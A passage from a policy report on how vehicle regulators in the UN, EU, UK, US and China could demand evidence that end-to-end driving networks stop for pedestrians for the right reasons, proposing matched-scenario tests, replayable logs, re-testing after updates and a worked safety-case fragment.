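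Japan has not yet proposed any such rule. Under the procedure in its paper, the group would first identify the issues, then discuss them, including whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and then draft amendments. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the agenda for the drafting group's meeting in The Hague on 7 to 11 December 2026 includes end-to-end systems and assessments of the "competent and careful" driver and of SOTIF. SOTIF, the safety of the intended functionality, concerns hazards that arise although nothing has broken. Shortcuts fit that description because a network that stops for stripes is doing what it learned to do.

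Under the mandate requested for this second phase, draft amendments would be due by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Developers already run end-to-end systems on public roads, so the first applications for approval will probably come before then, under the general provisions. A reviewer can still ask about shortcuts under those provisions, but a manufacturer can reasonably reply that no rule required it to keep that kind of evidence.

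The supply chain may make the evidence harder to get. Carmakers such as Nissan and Mercedes buy driving software from Wayve, and the company that applies for a vehicle's approval may not be the one that trained the network. The UK and its approval authority have suggested letting suppliers obtain a separate approval for the driving system, much as they can for tyres or lights. An authority could then audit the developer directly, without repeating the work for every vehicle model. Their paper also lists drawbacks, GlobalAutoRegs reports, including that information could be withheld and that legal responsibility would be unclear. Shortcuts can depend on camera positions and other features of the vehicle, so tests in the finished car would still be necessary, and the paper proposes validation in vehicles.

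### The proposed AI management system and the reference document

The Netherlands has proposed to regulate the developer's process instead of the trained model. Under its October 2026 plan, a manufacturer would run an "AI management system" alongside its existing systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. This system would cover data handling, model development and validation, change control and monitoring in operation. According to GlobalAutoRegs, one aim is to avoid product-specific AI test procedures and the re-approval of model updates.

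There is a good case for this, because a test procedure written for today's networks may be out of date before it becomes law. An authority that had to approve every monthly update would also delay updates that fix faults, as well as those that introduce them. Controlling training data well can also prevent shortcuts, for example by including pedestrians away from crossings.

But a sound process can still produce a flawed model. An audit of the process would have given the same result for Codevilla's two models, which differed only in their random seed but made different mistakes. The Dutch plan would therefore work better as an addition to tests of each release than as a substitute for them. It is presented as a complementary layer, which is consistent with keeping those tests, but the wish to avoid re-approving updates suggests it could replace them.

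Other UN documents are stricter about updates. GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) summarises a WP.29 text recommending that updates to AI functions should not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. A more recent description of AI in vehicles, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats every retrained system as a new version that must be validated, verified and assessed again. Neither text is itself a binding rule. Under the 2024 text, someone has to decide which changes are significant, which is hard because retraining can change the cues a car uses without changing its scores.

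The UN's working group on AI was created because approval authorities "lack a frame of reference for auditing such development processes", according to the proposal to create it (GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*). GlobalAutoRegs reports that the group is preparing a reference document on a schedule that runs to WP.29's June 2027 session. A catalogue from April 2026 lists 23 risks by stage of development, including "blackbox behaviour", insufficient test coverage and distribution shift, where road conditions differ from those in the training data. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a British proposal to add organisational risks, including a lack of independence between a system's developers and the people who verify it. That risk matters for explanations and replays because the developer usually has to run them.

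An authority could use the catalogue as a list of questions. If a developer had nothing to report on distribution shift, for example, the reviewer could ask how the system handles crossings painted in another country's style. But the reference document will not require anyone to answer. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group's drafting instructions call for conceptual language and no prescriptive guidance.

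### The EU, the UK, the United States and China

The main national and regional regimes differ most in what a manufacturer must supply besides good test results before its cars carry the public.

| | Binding law | Demands beyond test outcomes | Guidance and pending rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Regulation 2022/1426, for fully automated vehicles | Documentation that the system is free of unreasonable risk, a safety management system, and data from cars in use | Interpretation documents; Regulation No. 185 expected to join the EU framework |
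| UK | Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Authorisation, operator licensing and regulation of cars in use, on top of type approval | Most detailed rules still to come in secondary legislation |
| United States | General vehicle safety standards, crash reporting and recalls; no federal safety rule specific to automated driving | No federal duty to submit a safety case before sale | Voluntary guidance under revision |
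| China | Standard GB 44721:2026, for new types from July 2027 | Based on the draft GTR, with further and more detailed provisions | None needed for the standard to take effect |

The EU had a binding regulation for fully automated vehicles well before the UN did. In its recitals, the European Commission justifies requiring documentation on the grounds that these systems are too complex for performance requirements and tests alone to be enough. The documentation must address the relevant scenarios and the system's whole lifetime. This gives an approval authority a legal basis for asking about evidence beyond a passing test, though the recital concerns safety risks rather than the causes of behaviour. The European Commission (2026) amended the regulation on 3 March 2026.

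The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) publishes guidance on how authorities should apply the regulation. Its first interpretation document appeared in 2024, and an addendum on safety management and remote management followed in early 2025. A second addendum (JRC, 2025) covers the operational design domain and the tests that the type-approval authority itself conducts. Experts from a working group on automated vehicles contributed to the second addendum, but it is meant to help authorities interpret the regulation in a similar way and is not legally binding.

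The EU's AI Act leaves cars mainly to vehicle law, so its detailed duties for high-risk AI systems do not apply to them directly. The Commission must take those duties into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI components that serve safety. One duty is to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the people who deploy them to interpret their output. A future EU vehicle rule could build on this duty to require evidence about a car's decisions, but a car manufacturer cannot be in breach of it today. If the rule required only an intelligible explanation, a driving model might satisfy it by writing plausible sentences, without any proof that they reflected the real reasons for its decisions.

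In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act places authorisation after type approval, which lets officials examine a system a second time. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to inform the technical requirements at the approval stage, with the Act's own requirements added to them. The Act also provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving automated vehicles, and they will often need to know why a car acted as it did. But secondary legislation still has to set out the procedures for type approval, authorisation, licensing and monitoring. Until it does, neither Braisher's department nor a developer has a British rule that answers his question.

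American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the United States has no federal safety rule specific to automated driving systems. The United States voted for the GTR, but the GTR binds nobody there without domestic rulemaking. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes it as an attempt at a common baseline for countries that approve vehicles in advance and countries that rely on self-certification. The GTR may first affect American developers through foreign sales, since those who want to sell in Europe or Japan will have to prepare a safety case.

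On 31 July 2026 NHTSA opened a docket, a public file for comments, on updating its voluntary guidance. The proposed chapters include safety management, safety cases, advanced testing methods, remote assistance and data recording. NHTSA plans to publish drafts chapter by chapter and then combine them. Comments are due by 31 July 2027, though NHTSA may extend the deadline, according to GlobalAutoRegs. None of the proposed chapter titles mentions machine learning or the reasons for a system's decisions, though the chapters on safety cases and testing could cover both.

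NHTSA mostly waits until something has gone wrong to ask why a car acted as it did. For example, it is asking Waymo how its cars were meant to behave near schools and whether the school-bus recall worked. Such questions can be more specific than any in an approval procedure, because investigators have a particular event to explain. But they come too late to protect the people involved in the first event, and they don't uncover shortcuts that haven't yet caused an incident.

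China published the final, binding version of its draft standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026, and it will apply to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The standard covers systems that can ask a person to take over and systems that don't need a person to do so within their operational design domain. In January, China's representative told the UN working party that the national rules built on the draft GTR and added more detailed provisions.

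Some of the detailed rules cover what the car must do when a person fails to respond to a takeover request. It must switch on its hazard lights and be able to change lanes, and it should try to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. If a severe failure makes that unsafe, it may stop in its own lane. An examiner can check each of these actions from outside, which makes the rules clear to developers and easy to enforce. However, the examiner would learn little about why the car chose the roadside, and might not notice, for instance, that it recognised the edge of the road only where there was a painted line.

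## What evidence regulators can reasonably require

Most of these rules let a reviewer ask for evidence that a car acts for the right reasons, without specifying what the manufacturer should supply. If an authority accepts good test results alone, it may approve a car that stops for painted stripes. Requiring complete proof would rule out every learned system, because nobody can list all the cues a network might use.

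### Five tests of a reasonable demand

A demand for evidence is reasonable if it passes five tests:

- **Developers can meet it with present methods.** Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2025), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, warn that work on some requirements for trustworthy AI is still at an early stage. A rule that depends on unfinished research will either stop approvals or lead authorities to accept something weaker.
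- **An outsider can check it.** The authority or an independent laboratory must be able to repeat at least a sample of the results.
- **It is hard to game.** The cheapest way to satisfy it should be to build a car that responds to the right cue.
- **It does not prescribe a design without cause.** The authority needs evidence against a design before it rules that design out.
- **Its cost fits the risk.** A demand that suits thousands of robotaxis may be excessive for three shuttles that move at walking pace.

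Carmakers have argued hardest for the fourth test. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in 2023 their association, OICA, told a UN working party that existing vehicle regulations were still effective for the AI then used in vehicles, and that Canada's expert said technology-neutral requirements were preferable. In its *Position Paper on artificial intelligence* (2025), the suppliers' association CLEPA asks regulators to coordinate their work so that requirements don't overlap or conflict. The proposed mandate for the second phase of the UN rules also calls for provisions that are "performance based and technology neutral", according to GlobalAutoRegs.

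Regulators are sensible to keep rules technology-neutral, and they can still require evidence of why a car stopped. An examiner can remove a pedestrian from a test scene in the same way whether the car runs a neural network or a hand-written program.

### An explanation of every decision

Requiring the car to explain every decision seems the most direct answer to Braisher's question. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental organisation with 69 member countries, recommends in *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) that AI systems be designed to explain how specific inputs lead to specific decisions. Omeiza and Kunze argue in *Explainability* that a car should be able, whenever asked, to account for what it has detected, planned and done.

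If regulators required an explanation for every driving decision, examiners could check only a tiny share of them, because a car that plans ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. Developers could easily game the requirement by using a language model to write a plausible sentence for each decision without affecting the driving. The requirement would also favour designs that produce text. Omeiza and Kunze note that researchers in autonomous driving have mostly assessed explanations through user studies. Those studies can show whether people find an explanation clear or useful, but testing whether it is faithful takes other methods, such as changing the input and observing the behaviour.

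Regulators can more reasonably require explanations of selected events. Omeiza and Kunze cite a recommendation by Britain's National Physical Laboratory that investigators should be able to interrogate a driving system after an incident. A regulator could also require explanations of a few uneventful stops that it picks from the fleet's records. The developer would have to support each explanation with a test, which is practical for 20 stops but not for 36,000.

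### Matched scenarios for suspected shortcuts

A list of suspected shortcuts, with results from matched scenarios for each, best meets the five tests. The developer would state how it compiled the list, which software version it tested, and every result, including failures. Testing ten suspected cues with 100 pairs of scenes each, at 30 seconds per run, would take about 17 hours of simulated driving. That is very little for a company that already simulates millions of miles, although building realistic scenes takes more work than running them.

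The easiest way to get around this requirement is to leave an awkward cue off the list. An authority can counter that by adding cues of its own and by keeping a common minimum list, adding to it whenever an investigation finds a new shortcut.

The common list should cover the pedestrians as well as their surroundings. The International Transport Forum cites a 2024 comparison of eight pedestrian detectors, which on average missed a 20 per cent higher share of children than of adults. Under some conditions, they also missed 4 to 8 per cent more people with dark skin than people with lighter skin. Those detectors were research programs, so the figures don't describe any car on the road, but an examiner still has good reason to repeat the crossing test with a child.

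Industry might resist such a list. In *Artificial intelligence* (2026), their comments on the UN's draft reference document, the industry associations OICA and CLEPA asked the drafters to remove a paragraph on systematic performance disparities in favour of the one before it. They may only have wanted to avoid repetition.

*Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), which Britain's Department for Transport commissioned from the engineering company HORIBA MIRA, suggests that testers can learn more from each run by recording a failure whenever the car doesn't detect a pedestrian, even if the pedestrian stays out of its path and nobody is in danger.

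Suppose a car fails to detect one pedestrian in 1,000, and one in every 200 pedestrians steps into its path. If the two are unrelated, a tester will find about 200 missed detections among 200,000 pedestrians, but only about one will be dangerous. Counting every missed detection therefore gives an early warning with much less testing, though it does not replace matched scenarios.

### Evidence of faithfulness for any explanation cited

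If a developer supports its application with heat maps, concept readings or reasoning traces, the authority can ask for evidence that those explanations are faithful. It shouldn't ask for proof, because no current method can prove that an explanation includes everything that produced a decision. The developer can supply results from interventions that change the cue cited in the explanation, showing how often the driving changes with it.

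This demand adds no work for a developer who cites no explanations, so it doesn't favour any design. It also discourages developers from padding an application with attractive pictures they haven't tested. The examiner should select the scenes. If the developer has to run the tests, an inspector can watch and ask for some of them to be repeated.

### Tests that the authority chooses

The International Transport Forum warns that manufacturers may optimise for known scenarios at the expense of safety elsewhere, and recommends that authorities continuously update and randomise their tests. Drawing scenarios at random from a published family meets this concern. After a failure, the authority should give the manufacturer the recording. If it allows a second attempt, it should count both results.

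Building a large collection of scenarios is expensive, but authorities can share one. The Forum describes the British database Safety Pool, which holds 250,000 scenarios and gives contributors credits to spend on other contributors' scenarios. A shared pool is useful to a small authority, but developers can train on it too, so examiners would still have to vary the cues in the scenarios they take from it.

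HORIBA MIRA's report also proposes testing vehicles where they will operate. In its example, an authority should not approve a vehicle for a route in Milton Keynes after tests only in Greenwich and Coventry. The report was mainly about low-speed vehicles on defined routes, and repeating a full approval for every city would be excessive for a large robotaxi fleet. Regulators could more easily justify requiring a short set of matched tests with local road markings before the fleet carries passengers in a new city.

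### Logs that allow replay

Developers can already replay recorded scenes, and an outsider can check the result by choosing which event to replay and which element to change. The authority could require full sensor data for collisions and near misses, along with a random sample of ordinary stops. At about 14 gigabytes of uncompressed data per event, 200 events would take up less than 3 terabytes. The developer would also have to keep a working copy of each software version for as long as an investigation might need it.

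A developer could game the requirement by discarding ordinary stops that look unfavourable. This is harder if the authority sets the sampling rule in advance, such as taking the first pedestrian stop after a randomly chosen time.

Privacy is the main complication. A participant in the Forum's roundtable reported that an AI system performed differently on images with faces and licence plates removed, so a replay of blurred images may not reproduce the original decision. Replacing a face with an artificial one that keeps its main features should affect the system's performance less. The usual check that the car repeats its original decision would test this.

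### Repeated evidence after updates

A developer that has automated its matched scenarios can rerun all of them for every release, so regulators can reasonably require it to do so. This need not mean a new approval each time. The developer could file the results with each release, and the authority would step in only when they got worse or did not match the results from its own sample.

The International Transport Forum suggests recertifying cars when hardware or software changes beyond some threshold, and also periodically, because sensors degrade. For software, the threshold should depend on how much the car's behaviour changes in the matched scenarios, because a few altered lines of code can affect behaviour more than a large rewrite. Track tests cost far more than simulation, so the authority could reserve them for releases that change the sensors or produce unexpected results.

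### Readable intermediate outputs or a ban on pure end-to-end designs

Some researchers would go further and regulate the design. Experts at the Forum's roundtable in January 2023 wanted to guide industry towards models that are explainable from the start, instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. In support, the Forum's report cites an example from Rudin (2019) in which almost the same part of an image was highly relevant to two entirely different conclusions. Knowing which part of the image mattered was therefore not enough to explain the network's decision. Crash investigators would benefit most from an interpretable design, because they could trace a failure to a particular step.

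The experts also said that explainability need not reduce accuracy, but the same report says elsewhere that requiring it could reduce performance. A ban would also give up advantages that even Japan accepts end-to-end systems have, such as responding flexibly to traffic.

It also might not remove the shortcuts. In *Fail2Drive*, the planner that received exact object positions had readable input, but its success rate fell more on the changed routes than the rates of the three best sensor-based models did. The software in the Uber car that crashed in Tempe was also modular.

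Current evidence does not justify dictating a design by banning end-to-end systems. A ban could become justified if these systems repeatedly failed matched tests that modular systems passed.

Most developers could comply with a milder rule requiring every system to output a list of objects, but they could do so without making the plan depend on the list. A better rule would let developers choose which intermediate outputs to provide. If they cite an output as evidence, they would have to show that changing it changes the plan.

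A developer should not be able to use a closed design as an excuse for missing evidence. If nobody can replay the system's decisions or test it in altered scenes, the authority can refuse approval for lack of evidence, whatever technology the system uses.

### Trade secrets and the authority's own skills

Matched scenarios show how a car behaves without exposing the network's weights or training data, so the trade-secret objection is weak for most of the evidence recommended here. It is stronger for internal probes and audits of training data. The International Transport Forum suggests that an independent regulator or a third party could manage investigations without revealing more than safety requires. For example, an inspector could choose the test, watch it on the developer's premises and leave with only the result.

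HORIBA MIRA proposes that manufacturers submit a safety case report, which contains the information the regulator needs, and keep the much larger safety case themselves. This protects some secrets and gives reviewers an amount of material they can actually read. But a summary can leave out inconvenient failures, so the regulator should have the right to inspect any part of the full safety case.

A lack of skills is a more serious limit. According to the Forum, most of the relevant expertise is in private companies, and authorities will find it hard to build their own. Matched scenarios also help here, because designing them takes knowledge of traffic and statistics more than experience in training networks. Probes and other internal methods need specialists, whom an authority could hire from a university or a laboratory that does not also work for the manufacturer. An authority with nobody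 who can judge an internal probe should not ask for one, because it would learn nothing from the result and the developer would still bear the cost.

Governments have started to share what they know through a UN workshop on applying the new automated-driving rules. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the workshop, which has co-chairs from Canada, France and Japan, first met on 15 October 2026. It could be a good place to compare matched scenarios and agree on a minimum list of cues.

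### How the evidence enters a safety case

Even good evidence supports a claim only if an argument connects the two. Engineers call this the safety argument and distinguish it from a confidence argument, which gives reasons to trust that connection.

*Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning* (Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues, 2019) provides a framework for judging how much a performance result contributes to a safety case, and applies it to pedestrian recognition. For the crossing, a reviewer using this framework would look less at the score than at whether the measure and the test data fit the claim. A detection rate of 99 per cent is weak support if every pedestrian in the test data was standing on a striped crossing.

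AMLAS, the University of York's method for assuring machine-learning components, covers the work that comes before such a result. Developers using it make an argument at each stage, from safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment. It builds on earlier work such as *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, by Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, which offered reusable argument patterns.

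York was also a partner in the HORIBA MIRA report, which follows similar stages and calls for audits of training and test data for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. A data set that shows pedestrians only at crossings could be accurate but incomplete. AMLAS is easiest to apply to a component with a defined job, such as detecting pedestrians. In an end-to-end model, the component does all the driving, so someone first has to break "drive safely" down into testable requirements.

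ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), a specification on safety and AI from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), adapts this kind of work to road vehicles. ISO representatives presented it to the UN's AI group in October 2025, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It connects AI to the industry's two main safety standards, ISO 26262 on malfunctions and ISO 21448 on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). Carmakers and suppliers already organise their work around those standards, so they can analyse a shortcut as another hazard within their existing procedures.

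UL 4600 is an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, which Omeiza and Kunze describe as a safety-case approach. It covers the whole product and adds independent assessment and safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether a claim still holds once the cars are in use. For the crossing, one indicator could be how often cars stop when nobody is waiting or walking there.

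None of the four gives a regulator a ready-made test of whether a system passed for the right reasons. They help a developer organise the evidence and a reviewer find gaps in it, but somebody still has to write the claim about reasons and choose the tests.

### A worked fragment for the crossing

Suppose a developer claims that "the vehicle stops for pedestrians at crossings because it detects them", for one software version, in daylight, at up to 50 km/h. The table breaks this into five sub-claims.

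| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The system detects pedestrians at crossings | Detection rates on audited test data, broken down by age, skin tone, clothing and visibility | The test data may resemble the training data too closely | A much lower rate for one group or in a new city |
| 2. It stops because of the pedestrian | 300 random pairs of scenes, with and without her | A separate collision check may have caused the stop, or the car may react to a flaw in the edited scene | The planner still stops after her removal, or an edit elsewhere has the same effect |
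| 3. Other cues do not decide whether it stops | 300 pairs for each listed cue, such as stripes or a slowing neighbour | Nobody may have listed the cue that matters | A repeatable case in which the car stops with the stripes but not without them |
| 4. The simulated results hold on real roads | 20 pairs repeated on a track with varied dummies, and replays of real stops | The network may treat rendered people differently | The car responds differently on the track |
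| 5. The results apply to the software in use | A record of the tested version and a full rerun for each release | An update may have changed the cues | The cars run a version that nobody has tested |

The sub-claims about detection and the cause of the stop need separate evidence because a network can detect a pedestrian without acting on the detection. For an end-to-end model without a readable list of objects, the developer could use a probe to support the detection claim. The developer could also drop that claim and say only that the stop depends on the pedestrian's presence, which is what matters for safety.

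The last two columns follow a recommendation in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a collection of technical notes, to state doubts and defeaters explicitly. A defeater is a reason to stop believing a claim. Some defeaters are evidence that the claim is false, such as the car driving on towards a pedestrian when the stripes are gone. Others only remove the support for the claim. If the examiner discovers that every track dummy wore the same jacket, the track results no longer show that the car responds to people, although it may still respond to them.

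The notes also recommend measuring how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim, in a way that gives equal attention to the possibility that the claim is false. One simple measure with this property is

K = (P(E | C) − P(E | not C)) / (P(E | C) + P(E | not C))

where E is the evidence and C the claim. It runs from −1, for evidence that refutes the claim, to 1, for evidence that establishes it. With the pass rates from the earlier crossing example, K is 0.02 for a pass in the ordinary test and 0.66 for a pass in the test without stripes. A reviewer could ask for such an estimate beside every item of evidence, mainly because the developer would then have to say how a car with the suspected shortcut would have performed.

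Suppose that, with the pedestrian removed, the car drives on in 299 of the 300 pairs and stops once for no reason anybody can find. With 95 per cent confidence, the true rate of such stops is then below about 1.6 per cent. The second sub-claim survives, with the unexplained stop recorded as an open doubt.

In the stripes test, the car stops for the pedestrian in all 300 scenes with paint, but in two of the scenes without paint it drives on every time the developer runs them. The average pass rate is still above 99 per cent, but either failure could have been a collision, and together they disprove the third sub-claim. The developer can retrain the network and run everything again, or narrow the claim to crossings with visible paint, in which case it must also show how the car will avoid or safely handle crossings where the paint has worn away.

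An authority shouldn't set a pass mark for combined confidence in the whole fragment, because that figure depends on whether errors in the sub-claims tend to occur together, which the reviewer rarely knows. Suppose a reviewer is 90 per cent confident in each of the five sub-claims, and the overall claim needs all of them. The combined confidence is 59 per cent if the errors are independent, but it could be as low as 50 per cent if they never occur together or as high as 90 per cent if they always do. The calculation is still useful because it shows that five fairly convincing sub-claims may add up to an unconvincing case.

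Burton and Herd's *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* examines how such uncertainty affects confidence in safety arguments for machine learning, and *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes revising that confidence while a system is operating. Until such methods have a track record in real approvals, a reviewer will probably learn more from a list of open doubts than from a percentage.

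The fragment also has to change with the software. When the developer releases a new version, the fifth sub-claim fails until the matched scenarios have been rerun. If the fleet then starts stopping more often at empty crossings, the second and third sub-claims become doubtful, and the authority can ask for replays of those stops before anyone is hurt.
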